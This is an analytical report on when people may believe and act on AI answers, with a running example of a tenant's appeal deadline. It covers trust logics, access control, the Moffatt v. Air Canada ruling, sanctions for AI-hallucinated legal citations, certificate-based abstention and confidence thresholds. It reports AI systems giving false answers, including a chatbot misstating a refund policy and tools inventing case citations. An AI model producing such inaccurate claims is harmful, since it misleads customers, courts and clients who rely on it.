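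In this logic, an agent trusts a source on one claim at a time, and Liau considers optional axioms that extend this trust. Under symmetric trust, anyone who trusts a source on F also trusts it on ¬F. This excludes a tenant who would believe the assistant if it said she had 30 days but not if it said she had less. Under transferability, if i believes that j trusts k on F, then i trusts k on F. That seems too strong, because i might not trust j. The tenant would have to trust the assistant merely because she believed a gullible friend did.

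Dastani and colleagues point out that Liau's logic describes what follows from trust but barely addresses where trust comes from. They add rules for topics and test questions. In their example, an investor needs the interest rate and has found three web services, but does not know which to trust. He already knows the euro-dollar exchange rate, so he asks each service for it. If a service answers correctly, he trusts it on all financial information, including interest rates. Magnus's objection to testing chatbots on familiar topics applies here too, since a service could be right about one rate and wrong about the other. But the formal rules at least require the investor to state which claims he is grouping together.

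### Sincerity, competence and validity

Robert Demolombe divides trust into beliefs about particular properties of a source. Amgoud and Demolombe (2014), in *An argumentation-based approach for reasoning about trust in information sources*, define six, of which three matter most here:

| Property of the source j | Condition | In the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | I_ij F → B_j F | If the assistant tells her 30 days, it believes 30 days |
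| Competence | B_j F → F | If the assistant believes 30 days, she has 30 days |
| Validity | I_ij F → F | If the assistant tells her 30 days, she has 30 days |

Trusting a source's validity on F means believing that the third condition holds, and likewise for the others. Someone who trusts a source's sincerity and competence also trusts its validity, but the converse does not hold. For example, a patient who thinks his doctor is only passing on a diagnosis made by a sincere and competent assistant can trust what the doctor tells him without trusting the doctor's own sincerity or competence.

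This helps with AI systems, because the tenant can trust the assistant's validity without deciding whether it has beliefs. If it has none, judging its sincerity and competence would not help her decide whether to rely on its claims. It would not be sincere in this sense, because it tells her things it does not believe, and it would be trivially competent, because it never believes anything false.

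Completeness, another of the six properties, is the converse of validity. If F is true, a complete source will say so. Amgoud and Demolombe give the example of a guard who warns residents when the lift fails. Residents who trust him to do this infer from his silence that the lift is working. A tenant makes the same inference when she takes the absence of a warning to mean that the law has not changed. She therefore needs a reason to think that the assistant would have warned her, which a record of correct answers does not provide.

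### Deriving the tenant's belief

With Demolombe's definitions, the tenant's belief follows in four lines:

1. I_ij F. The assistant informs her that she has 30 days.
2. B_i I_ij F. She believes that it has informed her of this. (The logic assumes that messages always arrive and that people notice them.)
3. B_i (I_ij F → F). She trusts the assistant's validity on F.
4. B_i F. She believes that she has 30 days, by lines 2 and 3.

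Without line 3, she would believe only that the assistant had given her this answer. Her evidence about the assistant, such as the lawyer's record of 1,000 answers, has to support that line. If she accepts it for a bad reason, line 4 still follows, because the logic describes only what she believes, not whether she is entitled to believe it. The record supports line 3 only to a degree, and Amgoud and Demolombe give a second version of their system in which trust and belief come in degrees.

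The derivation establishes only B_i F. To derive F from line 1, we would need I_ij F → F to be true, but line 3 states only that she believes it. If the legislature cut the period to 14 days yesterday, F is false, but all four lines can still hold.

*Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (2025) builds this limit into its axioms. It labels each belief with the set of sources the agent trusts. An agent who trusts a set of sources believes that beliefs based on them are true. But the axiom for inferring that a belief is true applies only if its set of trusted sources is empty.

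### Jurisdiction

Computers on a network also have to determine what to accept from each other. Burrows, Abadi and Needham's *A Logic of Authentication* (1990) analyses the exchanges by which two machines establish that they are communicating with each other and not with an intruder. A server that both machines trust often gives them a secret key to share.

When machine P receives a statement X from server Q, it reasons in three steps:

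1. P can decrypt the message with a key that only P and Q have, so Q once said X.
2. The message contains something new, such as a current timestamp, so Q said X recently and still believes it.
3. P believes that Q has jurisdiction over X, so P believes X.

The last step is the jurisdiction rule:

P believes (Q controls X), P believes (Q believes X) ⟹ P believes X

Step 2 guards against an intruder who replays an old message, but it does not establish that the content is up to date. The assistant could send the tenant a new message this morning with the figure taken from a superseded statute.

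For Burrows and colleagues, "Q controls X" means that Q is an authority on X and should be trusted about it. *A semantics for BAN logic* defines it more exactly to mean that if Q believes X, then Q rightly believes X. This is the property Demolombe calls competence, and the jurisdiction rule depends on it just as the tenant's derivation depends on line 3.

"A Logic of Authentication" uses "P believes X" to mean that P believes X or would be entitled to, and adds that P "may act as though X is true". The operator therefore combines belief, entitlement and permission. This is convenient for a machine that will use a key as soon as it concludes that the key is good. But it cannot describe a tenant whose advice service requires a caseworker to log every deadline for insurance purposes. She is entitled to believe the AI's answer about a deadline but may not act on it until the caseworker has logged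 it.

### Controlling a permission and controlling a fact

Access control is the part of computer security that decides whose requests a system should grant. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, write "A says s" when a person or machine A makes the statement s. They then define

A controls s as (A says s) → s.

Suppose s is the statement "the file should be deleted". An access-control list for s names everyone who controls s. If Alice is on the list and says s, then s follows and the server deletes the file.

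The statement s can also be a fact, such as "C's public key is K". Abadi and colleagues note that their notation does not distinguish facts from commands. The same formula therefore covers both A reporting what is true and A ordering what is to be done.

When s is a permission, A's statement can make it true. Suppose the manager of the tenants' service says that caseworkers may act on the assistant's deadlines without checking them. If the service has given the manager authority over this, the statement itself gives caseworkers permission. Similarly, Oma's confirmation authorises her passport app to submit a draft. Under the hand-off axiom, which security engineers use and which appears in the slides *Logic in Access Control*, B speaks for A if A says so. Evidence could not show that A was mistaken, because A's statement gives B that role.

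When an AI system states a fact, the statement does not change the fact. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, draws on a distinction that philosophers of language call direction of fit. A request such as "pass the salt" succeeds when the world changes to match the words. An explanation of why a proof works must instead match the facts, and a listener must be able to verify that it does.

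A speaker can use the same words to set a deadline or to report one. Suppose a judge who can extend the time for an appeal tells the tenant, "You have 30 days." The judge has given her 30 days, whatever the usual period is. When the assistant uses the same words, it can only report a period that the law has already set.

### What goes wrong when a system controls facts

Suppose a programmer at the service wants the assistant's answers to reach the tenants' calendars automatically, and adds the entry "the assistant controls F" to the access-control list. The software then reasons:

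1. The assistant controls F.
2. The assistant says F.
3. Therefore F.

If the legislature cut the period yesterday, line 2 is true and line 3 is false, so line 1 must be false. The programmer could put M in charge of a permission by adding an entry to the list, but adding an entry could not make the assistant right about the law. The entry in line 1 is a prediction that the assistant will not say F unless F is true, and the lawyer's record shows that such predictions fail for 40 answers in 1,000.

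The definition of "controls" also expresses reliability poorly. A conditional is true whenever its second part is true. If the tenant does have 30 days, then the assistant controls F, but so does her neighbour and anyone else, however unreliable they are. Reliability depends on how often a source is right over a class of claims, which a single conditional cannot express.

The error can also spread from facts to permissions. Suppose the list contains entries for two sources:

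- The official database controls F, and it says F.
- The court notice controls ¬F, and it says ¬F.

Both F and ¬F follow. The access-control calculus includes classical logic, in which everything follows from a contradiction, so the software could also derive "the tenant's file should be deleted". Because of a disagreement about a deadline, the software would have granted every request.

The programmer can avoid this by keeping permissions and facts separate. The list could include an entry that M controls "the tenant may act on F" but no entry that anyone controls F. The software would send F to a check such as Alglave and Cousot's, which can record that two sources conflict without concluding anything else. The tenant could then have permission to act on F when F is false, or lack permission when F is true, and both situations have come before the courts.

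### A false answer that a customer could rely on

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. A webpage the chatbot had linked to stated the policy correctly.

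In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal had to decide, among other things, whether the chatbot's statement was untrue, whether the airline had been careless, and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. It also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot.

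In this report's terms, Moffatt was entitled to believe the claim even though it was false, and he did not need anyone's permission to buy a ticket. A defeater does not remove an entitlement if the person has not seen it and has no reason to look for it, so the correct page did not remove Moffatt's, even though it was one click away.

Unlike the tenant's assistant, Air Canada could have made the answer true by adopting a policy of accepting late applications. The tribunal treated the chatbot's message as a false report of the existing policy, not as the adoption of a new one, and awarded damages for the harm. The award of $650.88, before interest and fees, was the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. The statement was still false, but the award left Moffatt with about as much money as if the chatbot had been right.

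### What lawyers have to check

Lawyers face a stricter rule. In *LNU v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal court of appeals, suspended two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months. Their opening brief cited two cases that do not exist and attributed invented quotations to two real cases. The lawyers called the false citations typographical errors and offered real cases with similar names, but those did not support the brief's claims either. The court said it imposed so heavy a penalty because of the lawyers' repeated lack of candour.

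The court held that lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a brief with false citations, and that it generally does not matter whether the errors came from a machine or from the lawyer. It did not punish these lawyers for using AI.

The Fifth Circuit took the same approach in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. The court had considered requiring lawyers to certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but decided that the existing rules were enough. In February 2026, it fined the lawyer in *Fletcher* $2,500 for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. By then, a database kept by the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin listed 239 cases in which US lawyers had filed hallucinated material.

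The lawyers' side had won in both cases. The Ninth Circuit had granted the immigrants' petition, and the Fifth Circuit had overturned the order that the brief attacked. But arguing for the right result did not give the lawyers permission to support it with citations they had not checked.

A Tenth Circuit opinion quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* requires lawyers to confirm that every case they cite exists, that it stands for the proposition they cite it for, and that they have quoted it accurately. Looking up a case's name confirms only that the case exists. The brief in *Fletcher* cited a real decision as having reversed a sanctions award, when it had affirmed one. The Ninth Circuit warns that such inaccuracies may do more harm in the long run than invented cases, because a reader can often find them only by studying the source.

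Lawyers also cannot leave the checking to someone else. In the Ninth Circuit case, law graduates who were not yet licensed wrote the firm's briefs. The firm had banned AI and told them to check their own citations, and the lawyers who reviewed the briefs did not normally recheck the citations. A California appeal court held in July 2026 that lawyers cannot delegate the duty to verify authorities, as the Daily Journal's *Another attorney sanctioned for failing to check AI-generated work* (2026) reports. The court fined the lawyer in that case $1,500.

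These courts in effect forbid lawyers to rely on an AI system's citations. They require a lawyer to read each cited case and confirm what it holds, and a lawyer who has done so is no longer relying on the system. Filing a citation without reading the case breaches this duty even if the citation is accurate, although a court is unlikely to find out.

This rule does not let a lawyer decide, as the tenant does, whether a check is worth making. A lawyer whose research tool was right 99.9% of the time would still have to read the cases. One reason may be that much of the harm from a false citation falls on the judge, the opponent and the client, who cannot see how good the lawyer's tool is. They may not catch the error either. In the Ninth Circuit case, the government's brief did not mention the invented citations. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the court in *Noland v. Land of the Free*,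 a 2025 California case, fined a lawyer $10,000 but awarded the other side nothing, partly because the other side's lawyer had not noticed the fabrications. In June 2026, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a case because both sides had filed citations invented by AI.

### Whether clinicians can review a recommendation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the law excludes some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a device. The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains which software is excluded.

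Under one condition in the FDA guidance, the developer must intend the software to let a health care professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation when she diagnoses or treats a patient. The National Law Review reports that the agency will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. A doctor with thirty seconds to act may not have time to read the studies behind a recommendation, even if the software lists them all.

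This condition determines how the FDA classifies the product, but it does not settle what a clinician owes her patient. A lawyer has to read the case, whereas software can meet the FDA's condition even if its users never open the supporting evidence, as long as its developer intended them to be able to. A hospital that wanted its doctors to check each recommendation would need its own rule.

The condition is also separate from accuracy. Software that clearly explains a wrong recommendation could meet it. If nobody can inspect the reasons for a product's recommendations, the product would fail even if it were nearly always right. It would then be regulated as a device rather than banned, and its developer would have to satisfy the FDA's requirements for devices.

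### What a disclaimer removes

AI providers commonly tell users in their terms not to rely on output alone. Such a disclaimer can remove the tenant's entitlement if it gives her information, or her permission if it gives her an instruction. If it only limits the provider's liability, it removes neither.

A disclaimer weakens her entitlement only if it gives her a reason to doubt the answer. Suppose the service prints "AI can make mistakes" under every answer, right or wrong. A tenant who knows the assistant's record learns nothing from the notice about her own answer:

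P(right | notice) = P(notice | right) × P(right) / P(notice) = 1 × 0.96 / 1 = 0.96

Suppose the service prints a warning only under answers about recently amended statutes. By the lawyer's figures, the assistant is right about 70% of those and 98.9% of the rest. A tenant who sees the warning has a strong reason to doubt her answer, and one who doesn't see it has more reason to believe hers. A tenant who knows nothing about the assistant may learn a little from the general notice, but not much if good and bad systems carry the same notice.

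A disclaimer removes permission if it is an instruction from someone with authority over what the user does. "Do not act on a deadline until a caseworker has confirmed it" binds the service's own staff and a tenant who accepted it as a condition of using the assistant. But her right to appeal comes from the statute, so an appeal she files on day 20 of a 30-day period is on time regardless of the terms of service.

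An AI provider could not give lawyers permission to rely on its system's citations by deleting its disclaimer, because the courts decide what lawyers may file. Even a promise from the provider that the citations were sound would not excuse anyone from reading them.

A clause such as "we accept no liability for errors" concerns who pays if the answer is wrong. It removes neither entitlement nor permission. The clause may matter more on the assurance view, because the service would be refusing to take responsibility for the claim. Whether such a clause is legally effective depends on the jurisdiction. *Moffatt* does not settle the question, because Air Canada referred to terms in its tariff but never gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal a copy. A clear notice beside the chatbot's answer, telling customers to confirm the refund rules before booking, would have made it harder for Moffatt to show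 that relying on the answer was reasonable. A sentence deep in a contract that few passengers read would probably have had less effect, because it would not have given Moffatt a reason to doubt the answer at the time.

The service could write a more useful notice than "do not rely on this answer alone". It could tell tenants that they may act on a deadline the assistant gives if the statute is settled, but that they must ring a caseworker if parliament has recently amended the statute or if the ruling came by post at a weekend, because the assistant often fails in those cases.

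## Withholding a verdict when grounds are missing

Even if a notice tells some tenants to ring a caseworker, the assistant can still answer "30 days" without any grounds. The service could instead program it to give no verdict unless it can show its grounds. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) proposes such a rule for high-stakes domains, where an AI system's output can affect public debate, legal status, health, liberty or similar basic interests. A system may assert or deny a claim only if it can present a certificate of its grounds that auditors can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it must return Undetermined. The rule would apply to the tenant's deadline because the deadline affects her legal position.

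### Asserting only what one can show

The rule adapts an idea from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that mathematics consists of mental constructions. On this view, a mathematician may assert a statement only after carrying out the construction that proves it. Brouwer's followers worked out what this requires for each logical word:

- "A and B" requires a proof of each.
- "A or B" requires a proof of one of them, and an indication of which.
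- "If A, then B" requires a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
- "Not A" requires a method that turns any proof of A into a contradiction.
- "Something has property P" requires an example.

In Brouwer's intuitionism, failing to prove A does not prove "not A", and no one may assert "A or not A" before proving one side. For example, a mathematician may not assert that the digit 7 either does or does not appear infinitely often in π until someone has proved which.

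Brouwer also held that a statement has no truth value until someone proves or refutes it. Jülich does not adopt this view, and the proposal borrows only his condition on assertion. It would be odd to apply the view to the tenant, who has either 30 days or 14 whether or not anyone has looked it up.

Philosophers usually set looser conditions for assertion. Timothy Williamson holds that people should assert only what they know, and Jennifer Lackey that they should assert only what it is reasonable for them to believe. Under either norm, a speaker with good indirect evidence could assert that some official took a bribe, even if she could not name the official. Jülich's rule would require a machine to identify the official and the bribe.

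A good track record does not satisfy the rule either. The lawyer's 98.9% for settled statutes describes a class of answers, but a certificate has to support this tenant's "30 days". Jülich defends the stricter standard by comparing machines with journalists and experts, who can lose their reputation or face a lawsuit if they are wrong. A machine's verdict may reach the public with nobody clearly facing those consequences, and most readers will never contest it, so the grounds should be available when the system gives its verdict. This argument is stronger for a general chatbot commenting on politics than for Air Canada's, since a tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer.

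### What a certificate contains

A certificate can include grounds for claims about the system's own computation, such as "the score lies between 0.71 and 0.74". It can also include records, testimony and the findings of institutions, which support claims about the world. A citizen who doubts the score can ask an auditor to rerun the calculation. If she doubts a record, she has to use the procedures that gave it its authority, such as a hearing or an appeal. A system might prove that its score passed a threshold and still have no public grounds for calling anyone corrupt.

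Further computation on the same data can only narrow a sound interval, so any comparison the interval has already settled stays settled. Public grounds, however, can weaken when new evidence appears, even if the model hasn't changed.

The certificate records the claim, the witness for it, the assumptions, the scope, the relevant times and where the evidence came from. It has to pass three tests:

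- **Checkable.** An auditor can verify the witness and confirm that the sources are eligible.
- **Adequate.** The certificate also fits the case in hand, and people have a way to contest it. A genuine committee report about a different oil lease would fail this test.
- **Forcing.** The witness settles the question under the declared rules.

The operator declares those rules in advance in a deployment contract, along with the scope, thresholds and limits on computing time. The operator must also state in the contract who may request a re-examination, what they may challenge and what happens if they succeed. If a certificate relies on a finding in prose, the contract must include a way to confirm that the source contains the finding without relying on the model that extracted it. This requirement is meant to catch citations like those researchers found in AI search summaries, which pointed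 to real but irrelevant sources.

For the tenant's last day to appeal, the certificate could contain the section in force, the record that the ruling arrived on 3 March, the date calculation and the time of the database search. Jülich describes a system with such a certificate as entitled to speak. The tenant's entitlement to believe the answer is separate and depends on what she knows.

### When the output is Undetermined

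The system may give a verdict only if adequate certificates force exactly one side:

| A certificate forces "yes" | A certificate forces "no" | Output |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | assert |
| no | yes | deny |
| no | no | Undetermined |
| yes | yes | Undetermined |

These outputs describe what the system may say, so Undetermined is not a third truth value beside true and false. Whenever the system returns it, it must report at least one of five reasons:

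| Reason | What has gone wrong | Example from the tenants' service |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Public grounds are missing or too weak | Nobody recorded when the ruling arrived |
| Adequacy | A certificate fails a requirement, or nobody has a defensible way to break the claim into checkable parts | The delivery record belongs to another ruling |
| Model | Certified numerical bounds do not settle a comparison | A program reads a smudged postmark, and the bounds on its score lie on both sides of the cut-off |
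| Compute | The system reaches its limit on time or resources | The search for later amendments does not finish |
| Conflict | Adequate certificates force both sides | The database gives 30 days and a court notice gives 14 |

An AI system's reasons for withholding a verdict help users decide what to do next. For example, a tenant can look for a missing delivery record herself, but she cannot resolve a conflict between official sources.

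### A corruption allegation

Jülich illustrates the rule with a fictional chatbot. Citizens ask it whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption when he leased out federal oil reserves. The declared standard breaks the allegation into elements, and the chatbot needs a witness for each one. At first it has little evidence, but later a congressional committee publishes a report based on subpoenaed documents and sworn testimony.

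| Element | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| He held the office | established | established |
| He awarded the leases | established | established |
| The terms were below market value | no valuation of the leases | established |
| He received the alleged transfers | records incomplete | established |
| The transfers were worth at least $500,000 | $300,000 to $800,000: not settled | $760,000 to $840,000: established |
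| He received them in exchange for the terms | no finding | the committee's finding |
| Output | Undetermined | assert |

The chatbot compares a certified interval for the value of the transfers, from l to u, with a threshold τ. The element holds if l ≥ τ and fails if u < τ. Otherwise, the interval doesn't determine whether the element holds.

The first valuation, $300,000 to $800,000, has the threshold inside it. Its midpoint is $550,000, so a system that used a single best estimate might have counted this element as met. The second valuation starts at $760,000 and settles the matter. (Its upper end is higher than before because the new records led to a fresh valuation, not a refinement of the old one.)

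If the committee had traced every dollar but found no link between the payments and the leases, the chatbot would still have to return Undetermined, because the amount alone would not establish the allegation.

The chatbot can assert corruption after finding one favourable act and one payment made in exchange for it, but it can deny the open allegation only by ruling out every act and payment that could fit. An innocent secretary might therefore remain Undetermined for years, and Jülich acknowledges that readers could take this as a sign of guilt. The suggested remedy is for the chatbot to also assess specific allegations, such as that he took a particular payment for a particular lease, because it can refute these by disproving a single element.

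After the chatbot asserts corruption, a citizen who accepts the committee's finding can still ask who set the threshold at $500,000 and why. The certificate shows how the chatbot applied the threshold, but the institution that chose it has to defend it.

### The design lemma

A developer might hope to avoid Undetermined by building a system that gives a certified verdict every time. Jülich proves a lemma about what such a system would have to provide. Let p be a yes-or-no property, such as "the score is at least τ", and let Σ be the set of cases in the system's declared scope. The developer makes two promises:

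- **Binary totality.** In every case in Σ, the system finishes within its declared limits and answers yes or no.
- **Certificate soundness.** Every "yes" comes with an adequate certificate that establishes p, and every "no" comes with one that establishes ¬p.

By the lemma, a system that keeps both promises provides a witnessed decision procedure for p on Σ, which is a procedure that stops in every case with an answer and a certificate that establishes it. The proof assumes that each run leaves a finite record, and that a program can find and check the certificates in that record within the declared limits.

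1. Take any case x in Σ and run the system on it. By binary totality, it stops and answers yes or no.
2. By certificate soundness, the record of the run contains an adequate certificate for that answer.
3. The record is finite and a program can check each certificate in it, so a search through the record will find the right one.
4. Return the answer together with that certificate.

These steps work for every x in Σ, so they form a witnessed decision procedure. Therefore, if no such procedure exists within the declared limits, no system can keep both promises.

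The proof is short because the two promises contain most of the conclusion. The lemma doesn't depend on the undecidable problems of computer science. A service with only 1,000 cases could in principle store the correct answer to each, but if someone has lost the only record that would settle one case, nobody can produce a certificate for it.

The lemma applies to fewer cases than the proposal. It assumes that a certificate forcing "yes" guarantees that p is true, but a committee's finding can be wrong. Jülich therefore does not apply the lemma to the corruption example, where the duty to abstain comes from the output rule alone.

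Developers who cannot certify every case have four choices:

| Choice | Cost | In the tenants' service |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without a certificate | Some verdicts have no grounds that anyone can inspect | The assistant gives a last day to appeal without knowing when the ruling arrived |
| Treat a failure to prove "yes" as "no" | Missing evidence counts as evidence against the claim | The assistant tells a tenant without a delivery record that she is out of time |
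| Narrow the scope | Hard cases no longer count as unanswered | The assistant stops taking questions about rulings sent by post |
| Return Undetermined | Some users get neither yes nor no | The assistant explains which record would settle the date |

Jülich defends the last choice. Narrowing the scope can also be honest if the operator announces it, but it makes abstention rates hard to compare. For example, Undetermined answers could fall equally for two chatbots, one because its operator obtained records that settle old cases and the other because its operator excluded every question that needs a congressional finding. An operator could also lower the rate by relaxing the standard of evidence, so outsiders need to be able to audit changes to the contract.

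### Qualifying a claim instead of withholding it

A system with weak grounds could also give a hedged answer. Wu's *From Capability to Assertability* (2026), as Jülich describes it, shifts attention from what language models can do to which claims they may present and how. Wu considers, among other things, whether the evidence is admissible. Wu regards a qualified claim as appropriate when support is limited, and leaves the standards to the people and practices concerned. Jülich is stricter, because "It is likely that the secretary was corrupt" can still work as a verdict on the secretary, so it would need a certificate too.

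Suppose the database gives the tenant 30 days and the court notice gives 14. If the assistant answers "Probably 30 days" instead of "Undetermined", she could miss the deadline. Under Jülich's rule, the assistant may add descriptive information to an Undetermined answer if a certificate supports it. It could report both deadlines and their sources, and she could then file within 14 days to meet either one.

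The two approaches differ more when no safe course is left. If the ruling arrived 20 days ago, the tenant has to decide whether an appeal is still worth a solicitor's fee. A well-calibrated probability that the time limit is 30 days would help her decide, even though it would not justify a verdict. This is a good reason to let a system report probabilities, provided it presents them as probabilities and shows where they come from.

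### Answers that a proof checker accepts

A working system that abstains by default already exists for questions about tables. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, uses the proof checker Lean, whose small core program, the kernel, tests every step of a formal proof. The system handles a question in four stages:

1. A language model translates the question into a formal statement with a gap for the answer.
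2. Fixed tools look up or calculate values from the table, and the software records each result. The model cannot create these records itself.
3. Rules approved in advance connect table entries with claims about the world. One such rule might connect the figure in Alabama's row with the rate of HIV infection in Alabama.
4. The model proposes an answer and a proof, and the kernel checks the proof.

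If the kernel accepts a proof within a fixed number of steps, the system labels the answer VERIFIED. Otherwise it abstains. Ren proves that every VERIFIED answer rests on recorded tool results, the approved rules and the system's fixed axioms, and that every accepted step is valid given those. An auditor can rerun the proof without the model.

In one test, Ren prepared the formal statements for 120 questions in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered all 120 correctly within the system, and 114 when it had the same tools but no proof checker. In another test, Ren changed the tables to contradict what models had learned in training, such as by setting Italy's GDP to $50. The system followed the altered table in all 20 comparisons, while Sonnet with the tools alone followed it in 16. However, a VERIFIED answer based on the altered GDP figure would be false about Italy.

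The results were weaker when Sonnet had to write the formal statements itself. It got 101 of the 120 questions right, misstated four and gave no answer to eight. The other seven involved ambiguous questions or mistakes in the benchmark. With tools alone it got 114 right, so the guarantee came with 13 fewer correct answers.

The four misstated questions show what a proof checker cannot do. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that Lean's kernel checks proofs, not whether a formal statement expresses the intended claim. An auditor should therefore read the final statement closely, but need not worry about every odd step before it. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) makes this point about the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which critics had faulted for containing a trivially true predicate. If a sound kernel accepts a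 proof of the final statement, steps that contribute nothing do not invalidate it. The remaining risks include software faults and someone bypassing the kernel.

Ren's guarantee takes the table and the approved rules as given. Jülich would also require the source to have public standing and would let people challenge the rules. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) describes a formal language for science that addresses part of this by separating certified arithmetic from empirical support that later evidence can defeat. Its developers removed each check in turn and ran 655 inputs to see what the check contributed. Removing the check for complete support let through 18 more defective programs, and removing the check for required counterarguments let through five more. Checking the arithmetic alone would not have exposed the gaps in these programs.

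### Abstaining below a confidence threshold

The more familiar approach is to withhold an answer when its probability of being right falls below a set minimum. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approach, known as the reject option, to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for trading errors against refusals. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating the threshold t in the question and giving 1 point for a right answer and t points for an abstention, which has the same effect as penalising wrong answers.

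The test used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since replaced by newer models. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, each scored lower than a model that always abstained would have.

A model can also abstain often without applying the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the wording of the instruction rather than to the stakes.

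An operator can ensure that a higher threshold never produces more answers by applying the threshold outside the model. The result then depends on how good the confidence estimates are. When Moon calibrated the estimates on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, an external threshold of 75% scored worse than simply instructing the model to answer or abstain.

Operators can obtain a statistical guarantee on the error rate if new questions resemble those used for calibration. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) chooses a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the error rate among the system's answers below a chosen limit. With a limit of 2%, the tenant could expect no more than about two in every hundred answers to be wrong, but she would have no way to tell whether hers was one of them.

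A confidence rule and Jülich's certificate rule can therefore lead to different decisions. An assistant that is 99.9% sure of a deadline from its training would answer under a confidence rule but return Undetermined under Jülich's. If it had the current statute and a delivery record, it could assert the deadline under Jülich's rule even if the model's confidence was low. A statistical guarantee can form part of a certificate, but only if the declared rules contain a sound inference from the guarantee to the claim.

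Jülich contrasts Undetermined with a reject option that operators tune to get the balance of answers and errors they want. The contrast is only partial, because somebody also chooses the $500,000 threshold and the standard of evidence, and those choices affect how often the system abstains. An operator could publish a confidence threshold too. But a citizen who disputes a certificate can point to a particular record or element, which she can't do with a confidence score.

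### What certificates cost and what they miss

Certificates take time and money to produce, and a system that has to respond within seconds may be unable to check them. In the lawyer's figures, checking only the answers on recently amended statutes cost tenants 600 units per 1,000 questions. Suppose that certified answers are always right and that every Undetermined sends a tenant to look up the deadline, at a cost of 1 unit. Even ignoring the cost of producing them, certificates then do better only if the service can certify more than 400 of the 1,000 answers. This may be feasible for deadlines if the statutes and delivery records are digital, but it will be much harder for allegations of corruption.

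The rule also requires the system to identify which claim a sentence makes. Jülich does not solve this problem for open conversation and suggests restricting outputs to templates or forms, like the passport app's fixed-field messages. A chatbot that writes freely could mention the secretary's new yacht right after the oil leases. If the system does not identify the insinuation as a claim, no certificate check takes place. The rule does not cover tone or the selection of facts.

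Abstention can also affect some groups more than others. Tenants in shared houses, where letters go missing, would get "Undetermined" more often than tenants with their own front door. Jülich recommends tracking the rates by group and guaranteeing a quick route to a person who can help. Institutions need a separate rule for what to do in the meantime. If a benefits office must decide a claim by a legal deadline and the result is "Undetermined", some rule or official has to settle whether to pay.

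A corrupt institution is a more serious problem. If the secretary's opponents controlled the committee, they could publish a false finding or release only the damaging records. The finding might still meet the declared standard, and the chatbot would then repeat it with a certificate attached. Citizens could see that the verdict depended on the committee, but someone would have to investigate and object. Jülich cites an experiment in which visible sources did not make people significantly more likely to verify an answer. Jülich also concedes that challenging a corrupt committee requires the same public capacities whose decline motivates the proposal.

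Even an honest institution may be slow to update its official database when the law changes. Until it does, a certificate for "30 days" can pass every check even though the claim is false. An auditor who learns of the change can at least search the certificates for that section of the statute and find the other tenants who received the same wrong answer.

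## Testing whether people rely when they should

A certificate or a cited statute helps the tenant only if she looks at it when she should. To find out whether people do this, researchers give volunteers advice from an AI system, some of it wrong, and record when they follow it. The results are mainly relevant to entitlement, because they show how people respond to visible reasons for belief or doubt.

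### First answer, advice, final answer

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) state the usual standard: people should follow an AI system's recommendation if and only if it is correct. To test this, most experimenters record a volunteer's own answer, show the AI's advice, and then record the volunteer's final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used this kind of design.

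The first answer matters because a volunteer who ends up agreeing with correct advice may have held that view all along. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore leave out every case in which the advice matches the first answer. They calculate two rates from the rest:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** covers cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of these in which the final answer is right.
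- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** covers cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these in which the final answer is right.

Suppose volunteers judge whether tenants filed their appeals in time. They answer yes or no, see the assistant's verdict, and answer again. The researchers pick hard cases and collect 400 results:

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final answer right |
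|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 200 | 200 |
| wrong | right | 100 | 56 |
| right | wrong | 60 | 36 |
| wrong | wrong | 40 | 0 |

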